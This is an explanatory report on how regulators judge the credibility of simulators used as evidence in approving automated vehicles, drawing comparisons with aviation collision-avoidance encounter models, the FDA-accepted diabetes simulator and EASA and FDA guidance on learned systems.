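The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out the credibility assessment in Part 4 of its third annex. The assessment covers the simulator and how people use it.

The rules begin with the management of models and data. The manufacturer must record which version of each program produced each result, and keep those versions. Otherwise, an update could change the simulated rain and nobody could reproduce the tests behind the approval. The records must also show where the measurements used to build and tune the models came from, and which conditions they cover.

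Staff competence matters because people can misuse a good model. If one team validates a camera model only in daylight and another uses it for night tests, the night results are unreliable even though the software works as designed. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the people who validate the simulator and the people who test with it understand its limits.

The manufacturer then describes the toolchain and its intended use, including its assumptions and known limitations. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, lists an amendment requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. How much evidence they need depends on the risk, and tool qualification follows a similar principle. London notes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft GTR requires quality in proportion to the risk, without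 mandating a level of fidelity. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which benefits from stricter rules.

Code verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second at a constant 5 m/s². The exact stopping distance is 40 metres. A simple program that updates the car's position every tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 41 metres. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it gives 40.1. An error of one metre could determine whether a simulated car hits a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to document estimates of such numerical errors.

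A simulator can calculate correctly and still misrepresent the real world, so the next step is validation against physical tests. The manufacturer runs the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, then compares measures such as the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian. It has to justify the difference it will tolerate. London adds that it must explain any discrepancies. Testing parts such as the camera and tyre models separately helps to find the causes. Testing the whole toolchain is also necessary, because small errors in the parts can combine.

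The last step is to estimate the remaining uncertainty. Some of it comes from imprecise measurements and some from features the model leaves out. The manufacturer can then add a safety margin to the simulated results.

### Approving a shuttle for rain

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a driverless shuttle that runs at up to 50 km/h in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. It has simulated 20,000 encounters with pedestrians in rain and wants the results to replace most of its wet-weather track tests. An assessor could reasonably request the following:

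| Step | Evidence for the simulated camera and rain |
|---|---|
| Models and data | The software versions behind all 20,000 runs, and the means to repeat any of them |
| Competence | Proof that the test team knows the rain rates, speeds and lighting for which the model is valid |
| Description | A list of the effects included, such as drops on the lens, reflections and spray from other vehicles, and of those left out |
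| Verification | Checks of the light and raindrop calculations against cases with known answers, with estimates of numerical error |
| Validation | Matched real and simulated runs in measured rain, by day and night |
| Uncertainty | A limit on how far the simulator overstates the detection distance, and the safety margin based on it |

The shuttle needs about 26 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road. Suppose the manufacturer makes 59 matched pairs of runs, and the simulator overstates the detection distance by at most 8 metres. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, the chance of a larger overstatement in the next encounter is at most 1 in 60, provided that the encounter comes from the same mix of conditions as the runs.

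The manufacturer therefore subtracts 8 metres from every simulated detection distance. If the simulated camera detects a pedestrian at 38 metres, the corrected distance is 30 metres and the shuttle passes. If it detects one at 33 metres, the corrected distance is 25 metres and the shuttle fails, although it would have passed without the correction.

A 1-in-60 chance that the margin is too small might be acceptable for a shuttle that also detects pedestrians by radar, but would be far too high for one that relies on its camera alone. London reports that the draft GTR sets no accuracy threshold, so the manufacturer has to propose one and the assessor has to judge it.

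The physical tests need scrutiny too. A track's sprinklers may produce drops of a different size from natural rain, and a newly cleaned lens sheds water differently from a dirty one. The assessor should ask for some runs in real rain, with the camera lens as dirty as it would be after a day's driving.

If the manufacturer bought its rain model, much of this evidence has to come from the supplier. London writes that rFpro documents its tests, the range over which each part is valid, and known limitations. rFpro checked its simulated fog and overcast skies against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. Agreement with theory is evidence that the calculations are right, but only measurements can show whether the theory leaves out something that matters to the camera.

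### Who checks the evidence

The manufacturer produces the evidence. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an approval authority or a technical service (a testing organisation the authority appoints) examines it. Foretellix quotes a requirement to assess whether the manufacturer's tests are suitable, "in particular in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". The assessor can also run confirmatory tests.

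These tests may be virtual. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft in April 2026 under which a virtual confirmatory test should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This protects the manufacturer from failing a test that its simulator can't represent. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test can reveal only faults in the driving system. The simulated camera could see 8 metres too far in the assessor's runs, as it did in the manufacturer's. To check the simulator, the assessor needs to compare it with new physical runs.

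The engineering standards body SAE proposed stating explicitly that an assessor may identify situations missing from the evidence and request more tests under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor could also decide that tested scenarios need variations. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to validate its simulator only where it already knows the results are good.

Mutual recognition makes the first assessor's judgement especially important. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to authorities that grant one. A country could therefore admit a vehicle without having its own staff able to evaluate the simulator.

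In countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, no authority has to approve the simulator before the vehicles go on sale. The US regulator is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will take comments until 31 July 2027.

### Whether a learned simulator can pass

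Neither London's account of the draft GTR nor Foretellix's list of coverage provisions mentions separate requirements for learned simulators or a rule that excludes them. A manufacturer could therefore submit results from a world model, but some of the steps would be much harder to complete.

The first two steps carry over easily. The manufacturer can store the trained network, its training data and the random numbers used in each run, and it can teach staff to use the model properly.

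Describing the model's limits is harder, because its developers have to find out by experiment whether, for example, it learned to render the spray thrown up by lorries. Oefinger and colleagues' level L2 requires the same kind of declaration.

Code verification becomes much less informative. An engineer can check that the software runs the trained network correctly, but the network has no rain equation whose computed solution could be compared with an exact one.

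A world model can still be validated. The shuttle's 8-metre margin came only from matched runs, and the calculation would be the same for a world model. But a world model is harder to trust in conditions between and beyond those runs. If an engineered model performs well at 5 and 10 millimetres of rain an hour, its equations give an engineer some reason to trust it at 7, whereas a world model would need training data or further tests that cover that rate.

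London divides the evidence into the environment, the objects in the scene and the sensor, but a world model may generate all three together. Repeating a run with different random numbers measures how much the model's output varies, which is only one part of the uncertainty. For example, a model that never generates spray may give consistent results that are wrong.

An assessor could therefore accept a learned simulator's results for modest variations on drives that the manufacturer has also made in reality, but would have little basis for accepting results from a generated storm unlike any in the records.

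Regulators have so far paid more attention to AI in the vehicle than to AI in the simulator. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether driving systems that use a single AI model from perception to decision need their own requirements. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover training data, validation and changes to models. A manufacturer could keep records of the same things for a learned simulator, which would help an assessor trace its development. But the Dutch proposal relies on organisational processes instead of technical requirements, so compliance would not establish that the simulated rain looks realistic in the camera images.

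### Extending virtual tests to other vehicle rules

Governments are also discussing whether to allow simulation more widely in vehicle approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises France's report on a workshop in May 2026 with up to 55 participants. Most participants wanted to base a general text on the new rules for automated driving instead of UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars. They agreed that the best way to introduce the text would be to amend a resolution shared by both vehicle treaties.

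They also held that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing. Participants still had to agree on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills that auditors need. France planned a second workshop for 25 September.

Simulation is easier to validate when it replaces a fixed physical test. For an emergency brake, a manufacturer can run a prescribed approach to a stationary car both physically and in simulation, then compare the speed at impact. Automated driving has no complete list of prescribed situations, so the manufacturer must also justify its choice of scenarios. A general text based on the new rules would need to keep validating the simulator separate from justifying the scenarios. Otherwise, a simulator that reproduces a few standard braking tests could be accepted as evidence for city driving, where nobody has compared it with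 reality.

### Thresholds and discretion

There are good reasons not to write one accuracy figure into law. A 20-centimetre error in a pedestrian's position could decide whether a car hits someone in a narrow car park, but it matters much less at 80 metres. A published threshold would also encourage developers to improve the measured score, which may not be what affects safety, as the comparison of Vista and Epona showed. London adds that accuracy depends on how a simulator is configured, which makes products hard to compare. An industry group at the standards organisation ASAM is working on common measures of simulation quality.

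Without a threshold, though, much depends on the assessor. The manufacturer chooses the measures, the tolerances and most of the scenarios, and it knows the simulator far better than any outsider. Checking the results against the manufacturer's own tolerances shows only whether the submission is consistent. Judging whether those tolerances are safe is a separate task, and two competent assessors could disagree about the shuttle's 1 in 60.

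In September 2026, the UK also listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

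Guidance may narrow the differences between assessors. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a document that gives explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text, including the parts on simulation credibility. A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the Commission has prepared an outlook on the credibility and testing provisions.

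Those amendments could make the assessment stricter without setting a universal accuracy figure. They could require the manufacturer to freeze the simulator before the assessor selects some of the physical validation runs, and to report the number of runs and the largest error as well as the average. The shuttle's assessor would still have to decide whether 1 in 60 was acceptable, but the manufacturer could no longer get that figure by choosing the 59 easiest runs.

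## How aviation and medicine have accepted simulators

Regulators accepted simulators fitted to data long before the UN wrote its rules for automated vehicles. Since the 1980s, aviation authorities have used statistical models of air traffic to judge systems that prevent mid-air collisions. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for insulin-control algorithms. Neither simulator produces images, and both kinds of product went through further tests before the public relied on them.

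### Generating encounters between aircraft

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers tested TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. TCAS follows handwritten rules, whereas ACAS X uses a table that scores each manoeuvre in each situation. Its developers calculated the scores by working backwards from possible collisions.

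Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, so developers cannot test a collision avoidance system by waiting for collisions, and flight tests cover only a few situations. They therefore use an encounter model, a statistical model that generates pairs of flight paths for the last minute or so before two aircraft pass each other. They simulate each encounter with and without the system and compare the results.

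MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built new encounter models for the US government using records from 130 radars. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes two kinds. One covers encounters in which air traffic control is handling at least one of the aircraft, so the two paths may depend on each other. The other covers aircraft that meet by chance while their pilots navigate by sight. For the first kind, the laboratory collected 427,367 encounters, about 250 times as many as went into the first American model, in the 1980s.

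The fitting works as follows:

1. Software joins the radar reports into flight paths and finds pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to react. (For chance encounters, single paths are enough.)
2. It calculates each aircraft's speed, acceleration, climb rate and turn rate, and records the altitude and the type of airspace.
3. It sorts these values into ranges, counts how often one range follows another, and turns the counts into probabilities.

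Suppose the radars recorded 10,000 moments of level flight at low altitude in one type of airspace, and the aircraft was still level at the next time step in 9,700 of them. The model then gives level flight a 97% chance of continuing under those conditions.

The researchers also had to decide which variables affect one another. For chance encounters, a model in which the next climb rate, turn rate and acceleration depend on nothing needs only 16 parameters, but it would combine fast turns with fast climbs far too often. Making every variable depend on all the others would take 7,651,840 parameters, more than the data could support. The researchers compared possible structures using a score that balances fit against complexity, and the best one had 9,296 parameters.

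To create an encounter, a program draws a starting state from the model's probabilities, then draws the changes step by step. In one published example, an aircraft turns left while climbing from 2,100 to 2,900 feet, and another descends through a 270-degree turn. They pass about 100 feet apart vertically and 460 feet horizontally. The radar data need not contain any such encounter. Separate models represent the sensors, the pilots' reactions and the movement of the aircraft. The laboratory could run several million encounters in a few hours.

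### Calculating the risk ratio

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Developers measure safety by how much the system reduces the probability of this. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the formula for the risk ratio, which in simplified notation is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_i w_i\, p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

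Here $p_i$ is the probability that encounter $i$ becomes a near-collision, with or without the system. It is a probability because the altimeters may be slightly wrong. The weight $w_i$ reflects how common the encounter is. Developers often sample dangerous encounters more often than they occur, to avoid simulating billions of harmless ones, and use the weights to correct for this. If a program samples one kind of encounter ten times too often, each example gets a tenth of the weight.

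This invented example has three kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | Weight | Near-collisions without the system | Near-collisions with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft drift together slowly | 0.6 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Paths cross | 0.3 | 10% | 1% |
| One aircraft turns suddenly | 0.1 | 50% | 12% |

Without the system, the weighted probability is $0.012 + 0.030 + 0.050 = 0.092$. With it, the probability is $0.0006 + 0.003 + 0.012 = 0.0156$. The risk ratio is $0.0156/0.092 \approx 0.17$, so the system prevents about 83% of near-collisions.

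The International Civil Aviation Organization limits the risk ratio to 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one. The invented system would only just meet the first limit. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and 62 if both do, or ratios of about 0.13 and 0.02. *Speed Change Advisories* reports that a system that only told aircraft to speed up or slow down missed both limits.

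A ratio is less sensitive to some of the simulator's errors than a collision rate is. If the model makes every kind of encounter twice as common as it really is, both sums double and the ratio stays the same. But if the model makes encounters with sudden turns too rare, the ratio will look too good, because the system handles those encounters worst.

### What the flight tests checked

Kochenderfer and colleagues chose their model's structure by scoring how well each candidate explained the radar data used to build the model. Their article doesn't report testing the model on radar records set aside for that purpose. The real-world evidence that Katz, Moss and colleagues describe comes mainly from flights of the collision avoidance system itself.

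While developing ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. It used the data to update and validate its simulation tools, and found several performance problems. The flights could show whether the simulated sensors, pilots and advice matched the real ones, but not whether the encounter model generates each kind of encounter as often as it occurs, because the team wrote the scripts and kept the aircraft safely apart. Accuracy and coverage therefore needed separate evidence, as they do for a camera simulator.

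The team then flew ACAS Xa around the United States for nine months without scripts. They found that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes, even though the developers had already spent 15 months repeatedly testing the logic in simulation and adjusting it.

Such long tuning carries a risk that the system will fit the simulator better than it fits real encounters, particularly as Lincoln Laboratory worked on both ACAS X and the encounter models. This risk is smaller because the laboratory publishes its probability tables for others to examine, and because outside groups often evaluate a new system before the standards committees approve it. Aircraft also broadcast a report whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to manoeuvre. Regulators and researchers collect these reports, so they continue to learn how the system behaves in real encounters after approval.

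### When the traffic changes

An encounter model describes the traffic at the time the radars recorded it. In the invented example, suppose new aircraft types raise the weight of sudden turns from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower the weight of slow drifts from 0.6 to 0.4. The weighted probabilities become 0.188 without the system and 0.0394 with it. The risk ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.21, which is above the 0.18 limit, even though the system hasn't changed.

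By 2008 the existing American models were more than a decade old and predated both the growth of regional jets and a reduction in the vertical distance required between aircraft at high altitude. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues delivered version 1.0 of the new model for controlled traffic to the US Federal Aviation Administration in October 2008 (*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*). Version 2.0 followed almost ten years later, in May 2018, according to the reference list of *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021). The laboratory also built models for other kinds of aircraft between the two versions.

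Aircraft that have not entered service have no radar records, so Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed building provisional models of them from test flights, performance data and expected routes. Katz, Moss and colleagues say that developers sometimes have to rely on expert knowledge, which makes the simulator partly a forecast of future traffic.

The original models also leave out some existing traffic. The model for controlled traffic excludes formation flights, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways and flights in special-use airspace. The model for chance encounters doesn't represent most balloons, gliders and ultralights. A regulator who reads this list can ask for separate evidence about gliders.

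### Replacing the table with a neural network

The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in compressed form. The network for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, became one of the first subjects of neural network verification. A verifier can check, for example, that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the other is below.

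For advice about turning, the table uses only seven inputs, all with plain meanings: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated vertically. The table also contains a reference answer for each situation it covers, so engineers can look for situations where the network's output differs, but no such table exists for camera images.

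Developers still need the encounter model to estimate how many near-collisions the network would prevent in actual traffic, because a network could satisfy every written rule and still give advice too late.

The version of ACAS X that regulators accepted uses a lookup table rather than a neural network. Katz, Moss and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes. Authorities have therefore accepted the encounter model as a simulator but have not yet settled how to approve a learned controller tested on it.

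Researchers have also used encounter models to evaluate networks that detect other aircraft. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) simulated encounters that would all end in a near-collision if neither aircraft reacted. Training a perception network on more data from high-risk situations reduced near-collisions by 33%. The encounter model determines where the other aircraft is, but not how it looks against a bright cloud. A test of a camera-based system therefore needs a second simulator for the images, and authorities' acceptance of the encounter model doesn't extend to that simulator.

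### Three hundred virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. An artificial pancreas does this automatically, using a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. A new algorithm could harm the first people to try it, so developers used to test it on animals beforehand.

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace those animal trials. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four components: a simulated patient, a sensor that makes measurement errors, a controller and an insulin pump. The simulated patient is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, these equations include separate models of the stomach, the gut and the insulin system.

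Each virtual patient is a list of values for the parameters in these equations, such as how strongly the body responds to insulin. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the researchers drew these values from a joint distribution fitted to the variation among real patients. The parameters are related, so drawing each one separately could create a patient with the weight of a child and the insulin needs of a large adult.

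The first version had 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It can simulate a day of treatment for one patient in under two seconds, so a developer could test an algorithm on all 300 in about ten minutes. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the simulator's results agreed with measurements in people.

The simulator's credibility depends on the real measurements behind its distribution of patients and on the physiology in its equations. The 300 simulated patients are drawn from that distribution, so they are not evidence in the way that 300 volunteers would be. If the distribution makes severe insulin resistance too rare, drawing three million patients from it won't correct the error.

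The FDA accepted the diabetes simulator only as a replacement for animal trials before a study in humans. *Diabetes Technology*, a review from 2012, warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends using simulation to test extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable and rule out poor designs. If a flawed algorithm passes in simulation, a supervised clinical trial may still reveal the problem.

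### A missing variable that people could name

The 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator did not model changes over the day. Real patients' response to insulin varies with the time of day, and their glucose often rises before breakfast (the dawn phenomenon). In these versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. That was acceptable for testing a single meal, but an algorithm that worked well all day in the simulator might have given a real patient the wrong dose at dawn.

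The 2017 version added daily variation, more kinds of insulin and a better model of sensor errors. Its developers calibrated it with a clinical test in which chemical tracers show how the body processes a meal. Its simulated days closely matched recordings from real glucose sensors. Researchers later added long-acting insulins, and *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* used the simulator to compare two of them.

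Not everyone uses the newest version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 patients and no daily rhythm, and states that this limits what its multi-meal tests can show. The versions differ so much that saying a product passed on "the FDA-accepted simulator" is too vague for a safety case. The developer has to name the version and show that it represents the conditions in the claim.

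### Learned controllers and learned patients

Researchers now use the simulator to test controllers that learn by trial and error. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines such a controller with a conventional one and tests the combination on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children in Simglucose, an open-source program that reimplements the simulator with 30 patients. One practical reason to use open-source code, according to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, is that the original simulator restricts developers to one commercial software package.

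Ten virtual adults are a small sample. If all ten did well and were a random draw from the simulated population, up to 26% of that population could still do badly, at 95% confidence. With 100 adults, that upper limit would be 3%. A developer who wanted to rely on a reimplementation of the simulator would also have to show that it gives the same results as the version the FDA accepted.

A controller trained on virtual patients can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator's equations, for instance by giving doses that are safe only because the simulated body clears insulin too quickly. Testing it on more patients from the same simulator wouldn't reveal this, just as SMIRK's tests in Pro-SiVIC couldn't reveal Pro-SiVIC's rendering errors.

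Developers could instead train a GAN on glucose recordings and use it as the simulated patient. It might reproduce patterns that the equations miss, such as the effects of stress or poor sleep. But people usually inject insulin when they eat, so in the recordings glucose often rises soon after a dose. A GAN that learned only this pattern could generate realistic curves in which insulin appears to raise glucose. It would respond wrongly when a new controller gave insulin without a meal, which in a real patient could cause a dangerous fall in glucose. In the UVA/Padova simulator, the equations determine the effect of insulin, so a researcher can check that part separately. A GAN would need tests with doses that patients don't usually take, which doctors can give only within safe limits.

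### What European aviation guidance requires

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) is the most detailed official guidance on learned systems among the aviation texts discussed here. It separates the operating domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. The component's ODD needs extra parameters that pilots don't normally consider, such as the brightness and contrast of the camera image or the blur caused by vibration. Experts must review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

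The applicant then has to show that its data are complete and representative. For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. This suits an encounter model with a few variables, but six parameters with ten ranges each produce a million boxes, and ten parameters produce ten billion. The boxes also cover only parameters that someone has named. EASA recognises this difficulty for cameras, stating that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". It expects most assessments of completeness to require considerable expert judgement.

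EASA allows applicants to fill gaps in their data with synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. Its requirements on accuracy, origin and relevance apply to all data used for training, testing and verification, so synthetic images must meet them too. Counting how many boxes are filled would not reveal poor images, since even Siemens' redrawn night scenes would have filled the boxes for night.

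Issue 02 doesn't cover systems that learn by trial and error. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds these systems and more advanced automation, and it accepted comments until 12 August. EASA's concept papers are guidance to prepare for later rules. The rulemaking began in November 2025 with EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation.

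For a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also took a position on AI-based tools that resembles the existing rules on tool qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity, the level of qualification should match the risk.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives limited guidance on how to define a component's operational design domain (ODD), even though the ODD is central to the developer's argument.

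### The joint standard for machine learning

Industry and authorities are jointly writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2019, EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE set up the joint committee that is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. In slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

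It is unclear whether the committee met that date, so a developer in late 2026 should confirm the standard's status before citing it in a safety case. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for two supporting reports, one on systems that learn by trial and error and one with further information on the standard.

### The FDA's risk-based credibility guidance

The FDA published general guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical-device submissions in November 2023, 15 years after it accepted the diabetes simulator. A developer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it, known as the context of use. The amount of evidence needed then depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

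The same diabetes simulator would need different evidence for different uses:

| Use of the simulator | Reliance on the model | Harm from a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two algorithms to develop further | High | Low, mainly wasted work |
| Replacing animal trials before a supervised human trial | High | Moderate, because doctors can intervene |
| Replacing the human trial | Very high | High, because patients would use the device at home |

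The ratings in the table are illustrative, but they show why accepting the simulator for the middle use doesn't justify accepting it for the last. Road-vehicle rules also tie the evidence to the risk, though the FDA's method makes the two parts of that risk explicit.

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar approach, also based on reliance and harm, for AI models that support decisions about drugs. Neither provides a ready-made test for whether a generator's images cover a road.

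### Which advantages an image generator lacks

The two accepted simulators have much in common:

| | Encounter model | Diabetes simulator | Image generator for a road vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Two flight paths | Glucose and insulin levels over time | Thousands or millions of pixel values per frame |
| Inputs | Named quantities such as speed and turn rate | Named quantities in physiological equations | Some named conditions and many unnamed latent variables |
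| Evidence from the world | 427,367 recorded encounters | Clinical measurements and sensor recordings | Driving video, much of it nearly identical |
| Question | How much does the system reduce near-collisions? | Is the algorithm ready for a human trial? | Is the vehicle safe on every image? |
| Further test | Flight tests and monitoring in service | Clinical trials | Depends on the developer |
| Maintained by | A research laboratory working for the government | University researchers | Usually the developer or a supplier |

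An image generator could gain several of these advantages. An independent body could maintain it, publish its limits and retrain it as roads and vehicles change. Developers could collect new images that were not used to train the generator or the driving system. Regulators could require track tests before approval and reports from vehicles afterwards, as aviation authorities do for collision avoidance.

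The small number of named variables is much harder to reproduce. Diabetes researchers could see that the simulator had no variable for time of day, and Kochenderfer and colleagues could list the aircraft they had left out. If a generator never learned to produce skid marks, its list of inputs does not reveal the omission. Geometric models of signs and runway markings keep the variables few and named, but only by leaving out most of what a camera captures.

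A developer can, however, use a simulator to answer a narrower question, such as whether a new braking system is ready for supervised track tests. The FDA allowed the diabetes simulator to be used for a similar question. Because a person on the track can still stop the car, the evidence that developers can already collect might be enough to justify using an image generator for this purpose.
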